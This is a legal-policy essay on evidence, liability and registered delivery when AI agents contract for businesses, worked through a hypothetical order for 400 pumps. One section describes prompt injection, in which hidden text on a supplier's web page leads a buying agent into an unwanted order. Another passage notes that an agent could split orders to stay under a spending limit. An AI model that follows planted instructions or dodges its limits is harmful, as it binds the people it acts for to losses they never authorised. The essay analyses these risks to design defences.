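In theory, the defendants could have rebutted the presumption. The Expert Witness Institute explains that once a defendant shows the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked. But the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the error records, and a subpostmaster had little evidence except a shortfall they couldn't explain. Civil claims raised the same problem. In Post Office v Castleton (2007), the High Court ruled that Lee Castleton was bound by branch accounts he had signed, and an order to pay about £321,000 in costs bankrupted him.

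Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption in England and Wales. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project, proposed putting the burden on the prosecution and dividing computer systems into three tiers. The barrister Stephen Mason wanted a regularly updated code of practice for judges and lawyers, Computer Weekly reports. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* pointed to a bug in the courts' computer system that had caused evidence to disappear. Most recently, a minister, Lord Stockwood, said in a House of Lords debate that work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. The presumption was still in force then.

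Horizon is a good argument against presuming that an AI agent's log is true, but a weaker one against the eIDAS presumptions, which cover narrow facts such as origin and time and rely on services that outside auditors have checked. It also matters who holds the evidence. The pump manufacturer is more like the Post Office than a subpostmaster, because it runs the system and has the logs. A consumer whose AI agent runs on a technology company's servers is much closer to Castleton, and a court should make that company produce its records before it holds the consumer to them.

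The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not data that a device merely records. A single log can contain both kinds, such as an AI agent's own account of events and automatically recorded sending times.

### Correcting a typing error

Laws on electronic contracts let people undo certain errors, such as typing an extra zero. The rules in the American model statute (UETA) and the 2005 United Nations convention are written for a person typing into someone else's system.

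Section 10 of UETA lets an individual cancel the effect of an error made while dealing with another person's software, if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly notify the other side after learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return or destroy anything received as the other side instructs, and not have benefited from what was received. The parties can't contract out of this protection.

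Article 14 of the convention is similar but covers business contracts, because the convention excludes purchases for personal or household use. *UN Releases New International Convention on Electronic Contracting* (Connolly and Ravindra, 2005) summarises a draft with the same requirements to notify, return the goods and take no benefit. The final version dropped the separate requirement to return goods and lets the person withdraw only the part of the message that contained the error.

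Neither right applies to the order for 400 pumps, because no human at the manufacturer typed "400" into the supplier's system. Even if the head of purchasing mistyped the number in the instructions for the manufacturer's own AI agent, that error was not made in the supplier's system. A confirmation screen would not help much either. A human who sees "400 pumps, €360,000" may notice the extra zero, but an AI agent that has decided on 400 will probably confirm it.

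The rules may even work against a company that uses AI agents. Suppose a clerk at the supplier types a price of €90 instead of €900 while dealing with the manufacturer's agent, which accepts at once and offers no way to correct the figure. The clerk's employer could withdraw the price under the convention, but the manufacturer has no such right when its agent gets the quantity wrong.

Another part of section 10 is more useful between businesses. If the two sides agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. For example, the companies could agree that the supplier's system must send any order above 100 pumps to a named human for confirmation. If the supplier skipped that step, the manufacturer would have a good argument for escaping the order. The official comments give a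 very similar example, in which a buyer's order for 100 widgets becomes an order for 1,000 because of the buyer's computer system or a typing error. Both errors are potentially correctable under the section, but it covers errors in transmission between the parties, and a court might not extend it to an AI agent that chose the wrong number before sending anything.

### Proving that someone manipulated the AI agent

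Manipulation will probably be the fastest-growing defence, because it is easy to allege. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, describes image changes that humans can't see but that alter what an AI agent recognises, as well as prompt injection that causes unauthorised transfers. Busch finds little in EU consumer law about how the consumer, the trader and the agent's provider should share the resulting losses.

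Who did the manipulating should matter more than the technique. If the supplier planted the instruction, it knew that the order did not reflect what the manufacturer wanted, and it should not be able to enforce the order even if it deceived no human. In English criminal law, a false representation can count under section 2(5) of the Fraud Act 2006 even if the fraudster submits it only to a machine, and civil courts could take the same approach.

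The case is much harder if a stranger planted the text without the supplier's knowledge. Both companies are then victims, but the manufacturer chose the AI agent, so the manufacturer has the weaker claim to sympathy. The answer should change if the text was on a page the supplier controlled and the supplier had ignored warnings about it.

The manufacturer has to prove the manipulation, so it needs to have kept a full copy of the page, because the supplier may have removed the hidden text before the trial. It can then test whether the text caused the order by running the same version of the agent 20 times with the text and 20 times without it. If the agent ordered 400 pumps in 18 of the first 20 runs and in none of the others, a judge would have good reason to blame the text. If it ordered 400 about equally often in both sets, the manufacturer would appear to be using the text as an excuse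 for a bad agent.

### The pump order, decided

Assume that the order carries the manufacturer's qualified seal, that the companies have not dealt with each other before, and that their contract has no special rules for AI agents. A court that treats the AI agent as the manufacturer's tool, with an exception for mistakes the supplier should have noticed, would probably decide the five versions of the case like this:

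| What happened | Result | Who has to prove the decisive fact |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier could see the limit of 40 | The manufacturer is not bound to buy 400 | The manufacturer: the supplier had the mandate |
| The limit was only in the manufacturer's settings | The manufacturer is bound to buy 400 | The manufacturer: the supplier should have noticed the mistake |
| A thief used the manufacturer's key | The manufacturer is not bound if it proves the theft | The manufacturer: someone else placed the order |
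| The supplier's page contained hidden instructions | The manufacturer is not bound if the supplier planted them or knew of them | The manufacturer: the text was there and caused the order |
| No human read the default notice | The notice still counts | The supplier: the notice arrived, with the help of a presumption if it used QERDS |

In the first version, the mandate defeats the claim for 400 pumps, but it is less certain whether there is still a contract for 40. The manufacturer admits it wanted 40, so a court might hold it to €36,000. On a strict view, though, nobody offered to buy 40, and the parties have to start again.

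If the limit was private, the manufacturer loses because this was its first order, but it may not have to pay the full €360,000. If it takes 40 pumps and refuses the other 360 before delivery, the supplier can normally claim only its loss on those 360. If the market price is €850, that loss is €50 a pump, or €18,000, plus any extra costs.

The presumption matters most when the manufacturer says its key was stolen. The manufacturer should look for a login from an unfamiliar place, a delivery address it has never used, and the absence of the order from a log that an outsider has witnessed. If the judge still finds theft and no theft equally likely, the manufacturer pays. If the evidence proves the theft, there is generally no contract, even if the manufacturer was careless with the key. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took that view in 2011, in a case where a man had used his wife's eBay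 account without her permission to offer catering equipment for sale. Her carelessness with the login was not enough to make her the seller. A careless company might still owe compensation to a supplier that relied on its seal.

The outcome of a dispute over the hidden instructions depends on what the supplier knew. If the supplier's own staff wrote the text, the manufacturer should win and may have a claim for its costs. If a hacker wrote it and the supplier had no warning, the manufacturer is probably bound, because it put into service an agent that would follow instructions on a stranger's web page.

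The unread notice is the easiest of the five, provided the supplier sent it to the mailbox named in the contract, because by saying "our software filed it" the manufacturer admits that it arrived. But the notice can't create a debt. If the supplier had seen the limit of 40 and shipped nothing, the manufacturer was not in default on the order for 400, whether or not anyone read the notice.

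## Extending registered delivery to AI agents

Registered delivery makes the case of the unread default notice easy to resolve, but only if both companies have accounts before the dispute starts. Italy achieved this by making registered mailboxes compulsory for companies. Germany created a similar system but did not generally require people to join, and hardly anyone used it.

### Italy's certified email and Germany's De-Mail

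In Italy's certified email system (PEC), the sender's provider issues a receipt for dispatch, and the recipient's provider issues one for delivery or failure. According to *Certified Electronic Mail (PEC)*, a guide from Italy's digital agency, AgID, each receipt has an official timestamp and includes the original message with its attachments. A supplier could therefore show a judge both the text of a default notice and proof that it arrived. A message between two PEC mailboxes has the same legal validity as a registered letter, and it counts as delivered even if the recipient never opens the mailbox.

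Companies, professionals and public bodies must have a PEC address, but it is optional for private citizens. AgID's *Statistiche sull'utilizzo della PEC* (2025) records 16.25 million mailboxes at the end of 2024 and about 2.9 billion messages that year. The agency counts both sent and received messages, so it probably counts many of them twice.

Legal deadlines drove much of the growth. Professionals had to have an address by November 2009, and the number of mailboxes rose from about 700,000 to 1.35 million in two months. Existing companies had to have one by November 2011, and the number rose from 3.1 million to 4.4 million, also in two months. Message traffic took much longer to grow. In late 2009 it fell slightly while the number of mailboxes nearly doubled. By late 2011 the average mailbox handled only 13 messages every two months, compared with about 30 in 2024.

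Germany introduced De-Mail by statute in 2011 to replace letters, faxes and registered post. Kommune21's *Krachend gescheitert* ("a resounding failure") reports the federal auditors' finding that federal offices sent 6,000 De-Mails during the period under review, while the government had expected six million. This saved €3,500, or about 58 cents a message. By December 2017, 121 authorities were technically able to use the system, so access was not the main obstacle. De-Mail failed in the federal administration, but the figures cover no other users, so they aren't directly comparable with Italy's.

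heise online's *De-Mail* blames the design. A message counted as delivered whether or not the recipient had opened it, which put citizens at a disadvantage. Providers also briefly opened messages to scan them for viruses. These are fair complaints, but they don't explain why Italy did better, because unread PEC messages also count as delivered and PEC providers also scan for viruses. The more likely explanation is that most Germans had no duty to open an account. With few people to write to, there was little reason to join.

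De-Mail was also costly to run. In its bill to repeal the De-Mail Act, the German government explained that providers needed expensive special technology and that officials had to check their compliance (Bundesrat, 2025). It added in papers for the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that services regulated under eIDAS now do the same job. The bill set the repeal for 31 December 2026 and became law in July as the *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026).

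### Official mail that nobody reads

Denmark went further than Italy by including private citizens. Since November 2014, residents aged 15 and over have had to receive official mail through the Digital Post system unless they qualify for an exemption, for example because of a disability. Companies had to join a year earlier. A letter counts as received once it is available in the mailbox, so someone who never logs in can miss a deadline they didn't know about.

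Exemptions help people who know they can't manage a digital mailbox, but do less for someone who manages well for years and then falls ill and stops checking. Digital Post users can also sign up for alerts by email or text message and let a relative or another person read their mail.

An AI agent could reduce the problem by opening every message as soon as it arrives. But it could make the problem harder to notice, because a mailbox with no unread messages looks well managed even if no human has seen the default notice. A company should therefore have ordinary code, not the AI agent, alert a named employee whenever a registered message arrives. If that person hasn't opened it within, say, two working days, the code should alert a deputy.

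### European Business Wallets

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed European Business Wallets, which would let companies prove their identity, sign and seal documents, and exchange registered messages across the EU. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the version that went to national ministers on 9 June.

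Every wallet would include QERDS, the qualified form of registered delivery. The Commission would choose one protocol for all wallets, so the supplier would no longer need an account with the manufacturer's own provider. The protocol would have to be open, royalty-free and end-to-end encrypted, which would prevent providers from opening messages as De-Mail's did. An action using a wallet's qualified services would have the same legal effect as one lawfully done on paper. That could settle whether qualified delivery can replace a registered letter, which eIDAS leaves open. But the recitals mainly discuss dealings with public authorities, so the effect on private contracts is less certain.

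The Commission would also run a directory of wallet owners that software could search. Each entry would give at least the company's official name, a unique identifier, its country and one or more digital addresses. Wallet providers would check the details at least every 72 hours. The supplier's AI agent could look up the manufacturer and send the default notice without asking anyone for an address. If the manufacturer had three addresses, though, the required details would not show which one a human monitors. The Commission can add categories of information later, and a label for legal notices would be useful.

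The owner could give employees and others different roles within the wallet. The wallet would have to detect expired permissions and prevent anyone from passing on more authority than they have. It would also log each authorised action with a timestamp and cryptographic proof suitable for legal proceedings.

But under recital 18 these authorisations are "of a technical nature" and do not create, limit or otherwise affect any power of attorney. Suppose the manufacturer configures its wallet to allow orders of up to 400 pumps when it meant 40. The log is good evidence of that setting, but it doesn't prove that anyone had legal authority to buy 400. Conversely, a limit of 40 in the wallet doesn't restrict a power of attorney that allows the head of purchasing to buy more. The wallet can check an existing power of attorney before it permits an action, so a careful company would keep its wallet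 settings consistent with its powers of attorney.

The Council of the European Union mentions AI agents only as a possible later use. Recital 28 would let the Commission update the technical rules to support "agentic AI or the provision of a digital identity to an owner's asset". The phrase "owner's asset" fits the view of an AI agent as its owner's tool. For now, a wallet user must be a human or an organisation, and must log in with at least a "substantial" level of assurance before using any function. Wallets must also support automatic interaction, so an AI agent could probably operate one under its owner's identity. Whether the wallet could enforce a limit such as "40 pumps" depends on a policy language that the Commission has yet to specify.

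The proposal is not yet law. Members of the European Parliament gave it a first approval in September 2026, with changes to help smaller businesses, according to MLex's *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval* (2026). On 29 October, the automated tracker BILL's *Establishment of European Business Wallets* (2026) listed it as still under negotiation between Parliament and the Council. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification* reports that EU leaders want a final agreement before the end of 2026.

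Even a quick agreement would leave a long wait before the rules apply. If the regulation enters into force in January 2027 and the Commission takes a full year over the technical rules, the main rules on wallets would apply from January 2029 under the Council's timetable. Public bodies would have to accept wallets from January 2030.

The Council's text would not require companies to have a wallet, which is closer to Germany's approach than to Italy's. The duty on public bodies would at least give companies someone to write to from the start. The Commission would have to consider within five years whether to make wallets compulsory.

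### Identities and instructions for AI agents

WE BUILD, a consortium that pilots business wallets, wants the EU to start on AI agents sooner. Its *Trusted Identities for AI Agents*, a short position paper from February 2026, describes an AI agent told to buy shoes of a particular brand, model and size for up to €100. The agent should be able to prove whom it acts for and deal only with genuine merchants. The merchant may have an AI agent too, so each agent would check the other's credentials and those of the person or company behind it. WE BUILD argues that this would also help merchants who now block AI agents because they look like bots.

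The paper recommends that the EU bring interested parties together to write a strategy based on its wallets, that standards bodies set up working groups on connecting wallets with AI agents, and that regulators put pilots first and make new rules only where strictly necessary. The signatories include managers from Google, Visa, Ericsson and Bosch. Some of their employers sell payment or identity services for AI agents, so the preference for light regulation is unsurprising. The technical case is still sound, because mutual checks would stop a fake merchant from taking the €100 and let the pump supplier confirm that it was dealing with the manufacturer's AI agent. But the checks would not show whether the manufacturer wanted 40 pumps or 400, or whether it received a notice.

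*Law at the Speed of AI* proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture in November 2026, which concentrates on authority. Its premise is that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible or whether anyone validly granted legal authority. The operator would register each AI agent as a "legal object" linked to a person or company. "Smart legal instruments", such as contracts with terms that software can check, would then govern what the agent may do at the moment it acts. They could also include a clause applying the legislation and court decisions in force at that time.

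The architecture treats approvals, delegation and legal correspondence as parts of the same problem, which is that one human can't supervise many AI agents. Humans would write down their judgement in advance and handle the cases that agents escalate. In the pump case, one instrument could let the AI agent order up to 40 pumps and require it to send larger orders to the head of purchasing and every default notice to the legal department. A company could enforce these simple rules with ordinary software.

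Putting legislation and case law into the same check is much more ambitious, because whether the supplier should have noticed a mistake depends on the history between the companies and what a reasonable salesperson would have thought. Judges usually decide that after hearing evidence. *Law at the Speed of AI* also argues that any economy with both human and machine participants needs this kind of infrastructure to keep functioning. That seems too strong, since a company's seal already lets a supplier find out whom to sue. The architecture has not been tested empirically, and its formal specification and threat model are still open questions.

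### Three levels of evidence

Companies can combine the existing tools now, without waiting for wallets or a new register. The sensible approach is to use stronger evidence for messages that are more likely to end in an expensive dispute:

| Type of message | Evidence | Human involvement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine messages | A digital signature and a log entry | None | A question about delivery dates |
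| Purchases up to €50,000 | The same, plus a mandate that the seller can check | Only if the order exceeds the limit for automatic orders | 40 pumps for €36,000 |
| Larger contracts | The same, plus registered delivery | A named person approves before sending | 400 pumps for €360,000 |
| Legal notices | A digital signature, a log entry and registered delivery | A named person approves before sending, and another reads on arrival | The default notice |

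Larger contracts need a mandate as well as registered delivery, because proof of delivery is not proof of authority.

The companies should put these rules in their contract, because otherwise an order for 400 pumps might bind the manufacturer even if it came in an ordinary signed message. A clause could provide that an order above €50,000 has no effect unless it arrives by registered delivery with a mandate that covers it. UNCITRAL's Model Law lets parties agree on such a procedure, and ordinary contract law often does too. The clause would protect the manufacturer from orders its own AI agent sends without meeting these conditions, and give the supplier a clear reason to reject them before shipping anything.

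The AI agent could stay below the €50,000 limit by splitting a large order into smaller ones, so the limit should apply to the total over a period such as a month. This doesn't require a shared quota system, because the supplier can add up the orders it receives from the manufacturer.

A supplier's AI agent might also send the manufacturer an ordinary message that is only arguably a notice, such as "Your payment is late and we may have to reconsider our position." If the contract requires registered delivery for notices, this message doesn't count as one, so the manufacturer doesn't have to search thousands of routine messages for legal threats. A supplier whose software used the wrong channel can send a proper notice the next day, but it could lose a right if a deadline passed in the meantime.

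A court might also decide that the companies had abandoned the requirement if the supplier accepted five large orders by ordinary message and the manufacturer paid for them all. The supplier's ordering system should therefore reject a large order that comes through the wrong channel, even if a salesperson would accept it.

### The cost of 10,000 messages a day

Suppose a company's AI agents send 10,000 messages a day. Of these, 9,800 are routine, 180 are ordinary purchases, 5 are large contracts and 15 are legal notices. Only the 20 large contracts and legal notices need registered delivery.

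The price of registered delivery depends on the provider, the country and the volume. The table's low estimate is €1.15, the official German cost of sending an ordinary paper letter (€1.00 for postage and €0.15 for materials). This figure comes from the Bundestag bill that repeals the De-Mail Act. Registered post costs considerably more, so the table also shows an assumed price of €5.

| | Registered delivery for everything | Registered delivery for 20 messages |
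|---|---|---|
| Cost per day at €1.15 | €11,500 | €23 |
| Cost per year at €1.15 | About €4.2 million | About €8,400 |
| Cost per day at €5 | €50,000 | €100 |
| Cost per year at €5 | About €18.3 million | €36,500 |

The figures leave out certificates, software and setup, but the selective approach is still cheap compared with a single large dispute. The €18,000 the supplier might lose on 360 cancelled pumps would cover more than two years of delivery fees at the lower price.

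Staff time would cost more than delivery. If an employee takes five minutes to approve each of the 20 messages, the work takes 100 minutes a day and costs €60 at an assumed labour cost of €36 an hour. Approving all 10,000 at the same rate would take more than 800 hours a day. This is a reason to be selective even where delivery is almost free, as it can be with a flat annual fee for a mailbox. If every delivery update arrived as a registered message, the people who monitor the mailbox would soon stop reading them.

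Delay matters less. At the speed Lan and colleagues measured, mandate checks on all 185 purchases and contracts would take less than a second in total. If registered delivery took ten seconds per message, nobody would notice the delay on a default notice, but a 30-message negotiation would take five minutes longer. AI agents could avoid this by negotiating with ordinary signed messages and using registered delivery only for the final contract.

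Capacity could also become a problem. Assuming that AgID counts most messages twice, about 400 companies that each registered 10,000 messages a day would generate as much traffic as the whole Italian system did in 2024. At 20 messages a day each, it would take 200,000 companies.

### Central providers and surveillance

Registered delivery gives providers a good deal of power. If one failed, all its customers might be unable to send valid notices that day. The Council of the European Union wants backup arrangements for wallets and would let owners move their data to another provider. A contract should still name a fallback, such as registered post, and extend short deadlines during an outage.

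Providers would have to be based in the EU and free from foreign control. This reduces the risk that a foreign government could cut off the service, but it also excludes some large technology companies and may reduce customers' choice. The *Joint statement by Austria, Estonia, Malta, Poland and Slovenia* (Council of the European Union, 2026) warns against making businesses rely on intermediaries where efficient public services already exist. Estonia, for example, has little reason to replace digital services that work well.

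End-to-end encryption would hide the text of messages from the providers, but not who wrote to whom and when. Wallet logs would record the time of each transaction, the other party and the types of data exchanged, and providers could read these logs where necessary to run the service. A provider might learn that the manufacturer had started sending contracts to a new supplier. If the manufacturer used registered delivery for only 20 of its 10,000 daily messages, the provider would see far less of its business.

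Encryption also stops protecting a message once it reaches the recipient's system. If the manufacturer's AI agent runs on a model hosted by another company, that company processes the default notice in readable form. A business with confidential contracts should check where its AI agent runs as carefully as it checks the delivery service.

### Small firms and partners outside the EU

Delivery fees are unlikely to exclude a small firm. At €1.15 each, two notices a month would cost less than €28 a year. Setting up the system and checking the mailbox are harder for a company with no IT or legal department. If a notice counts as received on arrival, a plumber who works alone could miss a two-week deadline while on holiday.

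The five member states also warned against disproportionate burdens on small businesses. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, recommends incentives to help small businesses adopt wallets (EESC's *European business wallets*). The Council's text would let sole traders use the registered delivery service without a full business wallet, and a recital calls for affordable prices. Larger companies can help by accepting notices from small suppliers by post and giving them longer to reply.

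A partner outside the EU may be harder to include. Under the Council's text, a foreign company could obtain a European wallet if a provider verified its identity, and the Commission could recognise comparable foreign systems. An American supplier could then use the same delivery channel as the manufacturer. But the legal presumptions come from EU law, so an American court would normally treat a QERDS record as ordinary evidence, and the supplier might have to explain how the service works and why it is reliable.

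The parties can reduce this problem by agreeing in their contract that a provider's record is enough to prove delivery unless the other side shows an error, and by naming the address each will use for notices. Courts in most countries will generally respect such terms between businesses. The terms would not bind anyone who had not signed the contract, or replace the treaty rules on serving court papers in countries such as China.
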